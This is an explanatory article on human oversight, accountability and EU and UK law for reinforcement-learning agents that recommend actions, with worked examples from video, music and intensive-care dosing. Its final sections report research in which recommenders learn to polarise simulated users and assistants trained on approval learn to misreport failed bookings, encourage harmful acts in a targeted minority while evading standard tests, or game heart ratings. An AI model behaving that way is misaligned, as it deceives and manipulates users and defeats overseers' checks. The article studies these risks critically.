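# Human oversight and accountability for reinforcement-learning agents that recommend actions to users

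## How learning agents make recommendations, and who answers for them

Reinforcement learning is a method of building software that learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. Engineers have used it to play board games and steer robots, and they also use it to recommend actions, such as which video a viewer might watch next, which dose of a drug a doctor might give, or which step an AI assistant should take or propose. A recommendation goes to a person, who may accept, change or refuse it before it affects the result. Human oversight means that people can monitor such software, understand it adequately, and stop or change what it does. Accountability means that somebody has to explain what happened when something goes wrong.

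Concerns about oversight and accountability are not new. Hospitals had rules about who signs for a prescription long before they had computers. Reinforcement learning adds a complication, because the software learns its behaviour from experience and may keep changing after people have begun to rely on it.

### The learning loop

A reinforcement-learning agent is software that chooses actions and adjusts its later choices according to the results. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and uses its policy to pick an action. The policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state the agent may meet. The agent then receives a reward, a single number that scores the result, and a learning procedure changes the policy so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. The process repeats with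 the next state.

People choose the reward that a reinforcement-learning agent learns from, but they don't have to specify the behaviour that earns it. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper for policymakers, gives the example of a robot that earns reward for every second it does not fall over, and so learns to run without instructions for its legs. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a music recommender built at the Russian internet company VK and tested on recorded data. The situation is the listener's history, the action is the next track, and the reward is 1 if the listener marks the track as liked, plus a tenth of the fraction played. A track that plays to the end earns 0.1 without a like and 1.1 with one.

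The agent's task is to make the total reward large over a whole run of actions, and the total usually gives less weight to rewards that come later. Written out, it seeks the policy π with the largest value of

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number, normally between 0 and 1, that shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay.

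The discount factor γ can change which song an agent learns to play first. Suppose a listener likes the first song of a session and plays it through, then skips the next two, giving rewards of 1.1, 0 and 0. With a different opening song, the listener plays it through without giving it a like, then likes and finishes the next two, giving rewards of 0.1, 1.1 and 1.1. At γ = 0.9, the value VK's researchers chose, the first session is worth 1.1 and the second is worth 0.1 + 0.99 + 0.891 = 1.981, so the agent should learn to open with the second session's song. At γ = 0.5, the second session is worth only 0.925, so the agent should learn to open with the first session's song instead.

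Real systems differ widely in how much they discount later rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese shopping site Taobao that halves the weight of a reward with each day of delay, so a sale a week away counts for less than 1% of a sale today. A bidding agent at Meta multiplies the weight by 0.9998 for each minute of delay, so a reward a day away keeps about three-quarters of its weight. This discount factor determines how much future reward the agent will give up for immediate reward, but a person looking at a single recommendation cannot see it.

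REINFORCE is one of the simplest methods for the updating step. It raises the probability of each action the agent took, and raises it more when the discounted sum of the rewards that followed is larger. Since the probabilities must add up to one, actions followed by little reward become less likely.

### Frozen, retrained, or learning in use

For oversight, how often the updating step runs matters at least as much as the method. A developer can train a policy once and freeze it. Meta's bidding agent, which bids in advertising auctions on behalf of advertisers, works this way. Rawat recounts that engineers learned its settings from logs of roughly 200,000 week-long campaigns and copied only the final settings into the live system, so it runs the settings they tested.

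Facebook took a different approach with an agent that decides whether to send a user a notification. The agent gets a new policy every day, learned from data that its earlier policies helped generate. In comparisons with the system it replaced, the agent performed equally well at first, then better as its own data replaced the older system's. At the ride-hailing company DiDi, the dispatching agent learns while it works. Between rounds of matching drivers to passengers, it updates its estimate of what a driver in a given place will be worth later.

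Frequent retraining can be hard to distinguish from learning in use. *OneLoc* (2025) describes a recommender for local shops and services at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The system trains on a stream of user logs and periodically copies the result to the live servers. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports continuous online learning for Kuaishou's live-streaming service, from logs that cover about 400 million users a day. In either case, a person would have little chance to inspect each version before release.

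### A video site, an intensive-care unit and an AI assistant

The best-documented recommender of this kind is YouTube's. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) describe an agent whose situation was a numerical summary of what a user had watched and whose action was to recommend one video out of millions. The reward depended on what the user did next, and a video the user ignored earned zero. The agent's "long-term" reward was the total over only four to ten hours. The agent was one of many candidate generators, programs that each nominated a shortlist of videos, and a separate ranking model scored the nominations before users saw any of them.

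The engineers could not let the agent experiment freely on viewers, so it learned mostly from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown, which reflected those recommenders' biases. The engineers demonstrated the problem with a simulation of ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old recommender favoured the worst ones. A new agent trained on the log without correction chose each item in proportion to its worth multiplied by how often the old recommender had shown it. It therefore favoured items in the middle of the range, and by that formula it would choose the best item less than 5% of the time. An "off-policy correction" weights each logged choice by the new policy's probability of making it, divided by the old policy's probability. With this correction, the agent found the best item.

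On the live site, the correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that came from outside the previously favoured videos. Users watched 0.53% more videos, but Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant change in watch time, their main measure. A further correction, for the fact that the page shows many videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85% and slightly lowered the number of videos watched. Each test compared a new version with the one just before it, so the gains cannot be added together. It is also unclear whether planning ahead contributed to them, because, as Rawat points out, the engineers never varied the discount factor in a test of its own and their simulations were not sequential. The near-tripling may matter most for oversight, because a manager who followed only watch time would have missed a large change in what the agent proposed.

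The standard example in medicine is the "AI Clinician" of Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), which recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers used records of past intensive-care patients. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and the possible treatments into 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The agent proposes one combination for every four-hour period, and its reward depends on whether the patient was alive 90 days later. It learned without treating anyone, which protected patients. But the records contain only the dose a doctor gave and what followed, so they can't be used to observe how the same patient would have fared on another dose.

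AI assistants get their reward from people's opinions. In the usual procedure, people compare two answers to the same request and say which is better. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant until its answers score well, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting version. Rawat classes this as a use of reinforcement learning in training, unlike a dispatcher that learns while in use. An assistant's policy typically stays fixed between releases. Its recommendations range from a sentence in a letter to a command to run on someone's computer.

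### Which large recommenders use it now

Most recommendations people see online probably come from systems simpler than reinforcement-learning agents. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a common industry practice of training a model to predict the chance that a user will briefly engage with an item, then showing whatever scores highest. In *RecoMind* (2025), Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues at Pinterest wrote that deployment of reinforcement learning in web-scale recommenders "remains scarce". They trained their own agent in a simulator because experiments on real users can make the service worse. In a live test on a video platform, the agent raised the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%.

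Even a company without such an agent may be running the loop by hand. Interconnects' *Recommendations are a game*, a 2020 blog post, observes that engineers who log behaviour, retrain a recommender and release the new version are doing slowly what a learning agent does automatically. YouTube's engineers had already disproved the post's other claim, that the big American technology firms were not yet using reinforcement learning. Gilbert and colleagues call the manual loop "human-driven RL". It matters for oversight because a person has at least had the chance to approve each step.

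By late 2026, reinforcement learning had become common in generative recommenders, which work like language models but generate the code of the next item instead of the next word. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, call a final round of reinforcement learning "standard practice" for these systems and list examples from Taobao, Tmall, JD and Kuaishou. Not all of the listed examples are in live use, since one Taobao team found the gain marginal and did not deploy the step. Kuaishou uses it on a large scale. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the first version of its OneRec recommender handled about a quarter of requests on the company's two main apps and increased the time people spent in them by 0.54% and 1.24%. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor for apps with 400 million daily users. The first version's reward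 came from a model's predictions, and the report warns of reward hacking, in which the recommender exploits quirks of the reward model without any real improvement. The successor therefore also learns from users' actual reactions.

Much of this is reinforcement learning only in a limited sense. Matveev and colleagues argue that OneRec learns to agree with its reward model rather than to optimise long-term reward. Chen, Yang and colleagues report that when Kuaishou showed the generative model's own top choices, time in the app rose by only 0.01% over the older system, and that the 0.54% rise appeared when a reward model picked among the candidates. The loop is common at several of the largest Chinese platforms, but agents that plan over weeks of a user's life are much harder to find in published work.

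The same researchers found that, on one dataset of office products, reinforcement learning improved the ranking of the first ten items, but the share of users whose next purchase appeared anywhere in the top 500 fell from 52.84% to 47.69%. Developers had largely overlooked this side effect because they usually checked only the top of the list. The log records a single next item per user, so training treats every other candidate as a mistake, including those that similar users go on to choose.

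### A dose recommender and the people around it

In an invented example, an intensive-care unit uses an agent that recommends vasopressor doses. Every hour, the agent takes in the patient's blood pressure, heart rate, laboratory results and current dose, and proposes a new dose on a bedside screen. A clinician accepts the proposal or overrides it by refusing it or entering a different dose. The agent earns reward when a patient leaves the unit alive and loses a little for each hour of dangerously low blood pressure. Once a month, the hospital retrains the agent's policy on the unit's records, including the overrides.

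The developer is the company that built the agent and trained its first policy. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use, in this case the hospital. The clinician is the user, who receives the recommendation, and here is also the reviewer, who is responsible for checking it. The affected person is the patient, who bears the consequences and may be unconscious.

In other settings, the roles are divided differently. If a pharmacist had to confirm each dose, the reviewer and the user would be different people. On a video site, the viewer is both the user and the affected person, and often the only reviewer, while one company is both developer and deployer. With software that recommends rents, the landlord is the user, and the tenant who pays the rent is the affected person. Roles can also shift without anyone announcing it. For example, a hospital that retrains an agent on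 its own records has taken over part of the developer's work.

Suppose the agent recommends a high dose for a patient with poor circulation in the hands. The clinician accepts, and the patient loses two fingers. The question "Who is responsible?" can then mean several things.

The patient's family may be asking about accountability, the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. The unit's medical director may have to account to a regulator for how the hospital chose, tested and supervised the agent, even if she did everything well. The family may instead be asking about moral responsibility, which concerns who deserves blame or praise for the outcome. A clinician who noticed the patient's cold fingers and accepted the dose anyway might deserve blame, as might an engineer who knew that the training records contained hardly any such patients and kept quiet. Or the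 family may be asking about liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. The law can hold the hospital liable even if nobody who works there deserves blame.

Blame, accountability and legal liability can each exist without the others. The engineer may deserve blame but have left the company, so no one can demand an explanation from her, and the law may give the patient no claim against her personally. If the clinician had approved the dose without reading it and the patient had come to no harm, there would be no injury to compensate, but the director could still call him in to explain himself.

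### Answering for a policy nobody wrote

In March the hospital's safety committee tested and approved the agent. The agent had since been retrained three times when it proposed the June dose. Nobody at the company or the hospital had written or approved a rule that patients with poor circulation should get high doses. People had chosen the reward, the measurements the agent receives, the doses it may propose, the discount factor and the records it learns from, and the rule resulted from the combination of these choices. Gilbert and colleagues therefore place the distinctive risks of reinforcement learning more in the original specification of the task than in single outputs, and they propose a standing document, the Reward Report, to record such choices.

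Most technology is used without a review of its code, and hospitals use infusion pumps this way. A committee can test a frozen policy as it would test a pump, and the results hold until the next release. If the agent is retrained after the test, the committee can no longer assume that the results hold. With either kind of agent, the committee also cannot get as full an explanation of the rules as it could from the programmer who wrote the pump's.

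This makes all three kinds of answering harder. The medical director can explain why the hospital chose this reward and this retraining schedule, but perhaps not why the agent proposed that dose. Blame normally depends on what people knew or should have known and on what they could have prevented, and in June the people involved may have known only how the March version behaved. If the company faces a claim for compensation, it can reply that it sold a sound product and that the hospital's own records introduced the fault. Testing that reply means rerunning the June and March policies side by side, which is possible only if the hospital kept a copy of both.

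## When a recommendation amounts to a decision

The clinician in the hypothetical intensive-care unit can refuse any dose the agent proposes, so formally the agent only gives advice. But if she accepts 98 of every 100 doses, has about a minute for each, and must write a justification whenever she enters a different one, the agent may be making most of the dosing decisions, even though she signs for them. This distinction matters legally because European rules restrict some decisions that a machine makes alone and are looser when a machine advises a person who decides.

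The more closely an outcome follows an agent's recommendation rather than the user's own judgment, the more the agent is deciding rather than advising. For an agent that recommends drug doses to a clinician, one way to tell is to ask whether the same patient would receive a different dose if the agent recommended one. If the clinician would give the same dose regardless, the agent has no influence. If the dose given nearly always changes with the recommendation, the agent is in effect deciding. Most systems fall somewhere between these two cases.

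The acceptance rate alone does not show how close an agent's recommendations come to being decisions. A rate of 98% might mean that the clinician signs each recommendation without reading it, or that she works out each dose herself and the agent is nearly always right. A hospital could tell the two apart in a simulator by showing clinicians the same case with different proposed doses.

### Ten levels of automation

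In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a ten-level scale describing how people and computers share a task. It appeared in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and engineers still use versions of it.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
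|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has chosen | Makes the whole choice |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Helps to work out the options and suggests one | May ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Carries it out or doesn't |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out after approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Selects an action and carries it out unless stopped | Has time to stop it |
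| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its program judges a report necessary | May never learn of it |
| 10 | Determines whether to act at all, and whether to report | Has no part |

Recommendations in the ordinary sense occupy levels 3 to 5. From level 7 upwards, the person can at best repair what has already happened.

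A single rating can hide differences between an agent's functions. In 2000 Sheridan, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The dosing agent might be at level 4 for choosing the dose but much higher for gathering information if it also determines which laboratory results appear on the screen. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), written by staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, similarly notes that by the time a person sees a suggestion, the system has already selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from it.

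### What moves a system along the scale

At level 5, a proposed action takes effect only if someone approves it, while at level 6 it takes effect unless someone rejects it. Suppose clinicians review 60 of every 100 proposed doses and reject 6 of those. Then 54 doses take effect at level 5 and 94 at level 6. The clinicians make the same judgments in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to the 40 doses that nobody reviewed.

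A veto also does little good if the user has no time to form a view. Thirty seconds may be enough for a clinician to notice a misplaced decimal point, but not to examine a patient's hands.

Refusing a recommendation can be harder than accepting it. The clinician who overrides must type a new dose and a reason, while the one who accepts clicks once. Operators may also hold back from overriding a system because it might later prove to have been right, according to the EDPS. If a patient deteriorates, the record will show whether the clinician rejected the recommended dose or followed it.

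Finally, people find it easier to disagree with a recommendation when they can see the alternatives. A screen that shows three doses, with the expected blood pressure for each, leaves more of the choice to the clinician than a screen that shows one. But the agent still chooses which three doses the clinician compares. Similarly, YouTube viewers choose freely among a few videos that software picked from millions.

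### Five hard cases

A video site that starts the next video after a countdown is at level 6. Refusing takes one click and a single video rarely matters, but a viewer who has fallen asleep accepts every recommendation. If the agent earns reward for the share of each video played, it then learns from videos the viewer didn't choose.

A dose pre-filled in an order form is formally at level 5, because the patient receives nothing until a clinician signs. A form that leaves the dose box empty and shows the agent's proposal beside it gives the clinician the same legal authority, but she has to enter a number herself, so a moment's inattention leaves the order unfinished instead of starting a drug infusion.

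If a rent takes effect at midnight unless the landlord rejects it, the reviewer has hours to decide, which is a long time for level 6. But a landlord's manager with 400 flats to check still has little time for each. The tenant, who will pay the rent, has no veto, so even an attentive reviewer may check whether the rent is profitable rather than whether it is fair.

An AI assistant that asks permission for every step is at level 5, but the user can still lack full control. If the assistant makes 200 requests in an hour, the user has an average of 18 seconds for each. The user also approves individual steps rather than the whole plan. Copying a file and sending an email may each look reasonable, even when together they disclose a confidential document. If the user tires of the requests and chooses "always allow", the assistant moves to level 7 or beyond for that kind of step.

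The user may never see the recommendation. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) considers recommendations that go to a software agent shopping or booking on the user's behalf. Each program seems to have limited authority on its own, since the shop's recommender only makes suggestions and the user's agent can reject them. Together they may be at level 7, because the user's own decision was the earlier instruction to buy, and the user finds out about the purchase when the parcel arrives.

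The researchers say whether that is acceptable depends on three things: whether the user can state the preference in advance, whether a machine can check the result, and how serious and reversible a mistake would be. Reordering the usual printer paper passes on all three, while planning a honeymoon fails. They also rate choosing a family's health insurance as suitable for medium to high delegation, with a person and an agent sharing the choice. This is hard to reconcile with their own rule that high-stakes choices demand human oversight. They suggest returning control to a person when the agent's confidence is low, but this works only if the agent can recognise an unusual case, and the EDPS considers it a flawed assumption that systems will do so.

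### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards of its own.

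The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this rule's apparent exemption for recommendations, which leave the decision to a person. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells lenders a score estimating how likely someone is to repay. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called "OQ" in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had assessed her, it gave her the score and an outline of the method but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

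In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the judges considered each condition of Article 22. They held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. As for its effect, the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The judges concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, they reasoned, people like OQ could not get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made and the bank didn't know how the score was calculated.

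SCHUFA's score therefore still counts as a decision when a loan officer at the bank reads the file, if the score largely settles the result. The judges did not define how heavily the bank must rely on the score, a difficulty raised in an analysis on Mondaq, a legal-commentary site. The only measure in the judgment is "almost all cases". The ruling also makes a scoring company's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores, which the company may be unable to observe.

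It is uncertain how far the reasoning applies beyond credit scores. The judges relied on there being three parties: the scored person, the agency and the bank. In the dosing example, the hospital both runs the agent and employs the clinician, so the gap in protection is less obvious. A court might treat the clinician's order as the decision and ask whether she was meaningfully involved in it. If she was not, Article 22 would let the hospital use health data in the decision only with explicit consent, which an unconscious patient cannot give, or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

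Most autoplay does not meet the requirement of a significant effect. A rent might qualify if software set it using data about a particular tenant, but a rent calculated from the local market for an empty flat is not a decision about an identified person.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain, and a pending EU change

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

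This wording makes clear that a signature is not enough, but the same Act loosens the rules on automated decisions. Organisations may now automate most kinds of significant decision if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, including health data, so in Britain the test of human involvement still matters a great deal for a dosing agent but rather less for a lending agent.

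The EU may change Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to recast it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken it. On 21 October 2026 member states agreed a negotiating position on the wider package of privacy changes, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations between the EU institutions come next. Until they finish, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment apply.

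### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system covers software that produces "recommendations" as well as "decisions", so a developer can't avoid the law by calling its output advice. The Act requires human oversight for every system it classes as high-risk.

The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The developer can build them into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

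| What overseers must be able to do | In the dosing example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the training records contained few patients with poor circulation, and notice if proposed doses start to climb |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output | Know that an accurate agent makes it tempting to stop checking |
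| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether the dose replaces the current one or adds to it |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Enter another dose, or switch the agent off for one patient |
| Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | Press a button that stops new proposals while the drug keeps flowing |

The duty on automation bias applies in particular to systems that give people recommendations. The halting duty requires more than a "stop" button, because suddenly cutting off a vasopressor can make a patient's blood pressure collapse. A safe state would probably mean holding the last dose a clinician approved and sounding an alarm.

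Article 14 of the EU AI Act adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 doesn't require this two-person check for systems that recommend drug doses.

Most of these duties concern what the overseer is *able* to do. A developer could largely meet them by supplying good training material, a clear display and a working override button, even if the clinician never disagreed with the agent. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the lack of clear standards for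 when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

### Which recommenders are high-risk, and from when

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, policing and justice. Recommenders on the list include software that ranks job applicants, scores creditworthiness, assesses eligibility for public benefits or sets prices for life and health insurance. The second is to be a regulated product covered by Annex I, or a safety component of one, when the product needs an outside safety assessment. The dosing agent would almost certainly qualify as a medical device of this kind.

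Annex III is an exhaustive list of uses, and it does not include recommending videos, songs or shop goods, or setting private rents. For AI built into the largest online platforms, the first check is the risk assessment and audit that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires.

Developers can claim an exemption for a listed use if the system does only minor work, such as sorting files or preparing material for a later assessment. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would deny this exemption to most recommenders. A program that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions can count as preparatory, but not one that gives a specific recommendation on the case, because the Commission considers that it plays "a decisive role". A system that profiles people stays high-risk whatever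 its task. Where several AI agents work together towards a listed use, the developer has to assess them as one system, so splitting a decision into minor steps does not secure the exemption.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the Annex III uses and in August 2027 for regulated products (Annex I), but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The dosing agent falls under the later date. Its oversight duties might be reduced before then, because the amended Act lets the Commission limit requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where.

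Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption is less clear for an agent that a hospital retrains every month, because retraining changes the policy but not the reward, the inputs or the permitted doses. One could argue either way about whether this changes the "design".

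### The token human

The word "solely" in Article 22 has an obvious weakness. In its note *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the London barristers' chambers Cloisters says the qualification "has long been a concern". If a decision escapes the rule whenever a person takes part, a company can avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve". The affected person then loses the protections for automated decisions without getting any real human judgment. The company may even be better off, because it can blame an employee when something goes wrong.

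Regulators reply that they look at the person's real influence. Guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018 rule out fabricated involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. Britain's standard of "meaningful" involvement follows the same idea, and the SCHUFA ruling applies it to scores. The AI Act largely avoids the problem when classifying systems. Under the draft guidelines, a developer can't remove a system from the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement.

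The EDPS would go further in practice, though it says its report is not a legal interpretation. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, it wants deployers to presume that the system is automated and oversee it accordingly. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to grade suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the grade. This suggests that the tool influenced their decisions, but the EDPS gives no figures on how often officers disagreed with the grade or what they would have done without it.

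The reply to the objection is right in principle, but it makes the law depend on what a clinician would have done if the agent had recommended a different dose. An inspector can check whether she had the authority to refuse, how long she spent on each dose and what happened to colleagues who overrode the agent, but these records don't establish that. Most disputes about token review lack the same evidence. Experiments could test whether reviewers catch bad recommendations, but few deployers have to run any. A legal presumption that the decision was automated would give them a reason to, because it would shift the burden of proof from the patient to the hospital, which would have to show that its clinicians exercise judgment.

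## How the agent's learning affects the people who oversee it

Any test of whether a clinician exercises judgment assumes that her judgment is independent of the agent she is checking. A learning agent can undermine that independence if its reward depends on how a person responds, because it can raise the reward either by improving its recommendations or by changing the person. On a video site, for example, the agent is rewarded when a viewer watches, but what he enjoys watching depends partly on what the site has already shown him.

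Whether an agent benefits from people's approval depends on its reward. A dosing agent rewarded for patients' survival and blood pressure gains nothing directly from a clinician's good opinion, but it would if the hospital added a point for every accepted dose. On video sites, users' responses make up most of the reward, and some developers of AI assistants have begun to include users' responses in the reward too.

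### Why an agent may change a user's taste

Suppose a site can show a user one of two kinds of content at each step. Content A earns 0.5 clicks per step for as long as the site shows it. Content B earns only 0.3 the first time, but seeing it changes the user's taste, and from then on B earns 0.9 per step. With a discount factor of γ, the two choices are worth:

Always A: 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5/(1 − γ)

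Always B: 0.3 + 0.9γ + 0.9γ² + … = 0.3 + 0.9γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both by (1 − γ) gives 0.5 for A and 0.3 + 0.6γ for B, so B is the better choice when 0.6γ is more than 0.2, or γ is above one third. At γ = 0.9, A is worth 5 and B is worth 8.4. At γ = 0.2, A is worth 0.625 and B is worth 0.525.

The agent can change the user's taste without being instructed to and without any concept of taste. It only needs experience in which clicks rose after it showed B, because the learning procedure credits earlier actions with later rewards. The threshold of one third is also low: if each step were a day, even Taobao's system, with its daily discount factor of 0.5, would favour B.

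The calculation is the same whether B is string quartets or gambling videos. A reward that counts clicks doesn't account for what the user wanted before or whether they are glad of the change.

An agent with γ = 0 would choose A, since 0.5 is more than 0.3. But if it ever tried B, the user's taste would change, B would then earn 0.9, and the agent would keep showing it. A short-sighted agent has no incentive to change anyone's taste, but it can still do so by accident and then make the change permanent.

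### Experiments on simulated users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of a user's opinions or preferences to raise its long-term reward. Its formal test compares the agent's policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what users want. If the two policies differ in any situation, the agent is exploiting user tampering. In the example above, an agent with γ = 0.9 shows B, but it would have shown A if B had kept earning 0.3. The test would count both the string quartets and the gambling videos as tampering, so a positive result does not by itself show harm.

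Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated an agent that made 30 recommendations in a row to one user. Each time, the agent chose a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source, and it earned reward for clicks. It used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. They assumed that an article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards, up to a 75% chance.

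With left-wing users, the agent spent about a quarter of the session finding out their leaning. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles for another quarter, and mainly left-wing articles for the rest. One of these users began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for right-wing ones. Showing this user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one therefore reduced the agent's expected clicks by 0.3, but it could raise the expected clicks from every later left-wing article by up to 0.35. The agent did the reverse with right-wing users. It polarised all five simulated users except the centrist, whose tastes it could not change.

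A crude alternative policy, which recommended sources at random for ten steps and then used only the most successful one, earned a similar reward, but repeated training runs still produced the polarising policy. A designer could have avoided tampering with little loss of reward, but only after noticing it.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes drifted towards what they expected the site to offer. An agent trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49, while a myopic agent, which considers only the next response, scored 5.71. When the researchers rescored the same choices by the users' initial tastes, the myopic agent's score fell to 1.99 and the long-term agent's to −0.08. The long-term agent's users had ended up with content that would have been worth nothing to them originally.

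In both studies, the researchers designed the setup so that the agent could change users, and the agent learned to do so. The results are good evidence about learning algorithms, but they don't show how easily real people change.

### Training on users' approval

Language models can learn similar behaviour from thumbs-up ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small assistant on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, where users could not see that the booking tool had failed, the assistant learned to report a successful booking or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users approved of encouragement. The behaviour appeared within a few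 rounds of training, although the assistant had already been through safety training.

The researchers then made only 2% of users in the therapy-style conversations respond well to harmful encouragement, and gave the assistant background information that hinted at who they were. The assistant learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original model. Reading conversations might not have helped much either, because a reviewer who picks 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none from the vulnerable group.

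The 2% result is the most worrying for oversight because average satisfaction would look excellent. But it depends on simulated users whom the researchers designed to reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such people is enough. This is plausible, but no one has measured how large that minority is in practice.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on a deployed system, Meta's AI assistant, whose users can put a heart on a message. The team trained a model to predict hearts and added its prediction to the assistant's reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the assistant on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

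| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The assistant learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Its tone also became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It is unclear how much of the 28% increase in hearts came from the goodbyes. Users put a heart on only one message in a thousand, so the gain is small, at about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues conclude that their method raises approval "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but this is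 hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score of the most heavily trained version.

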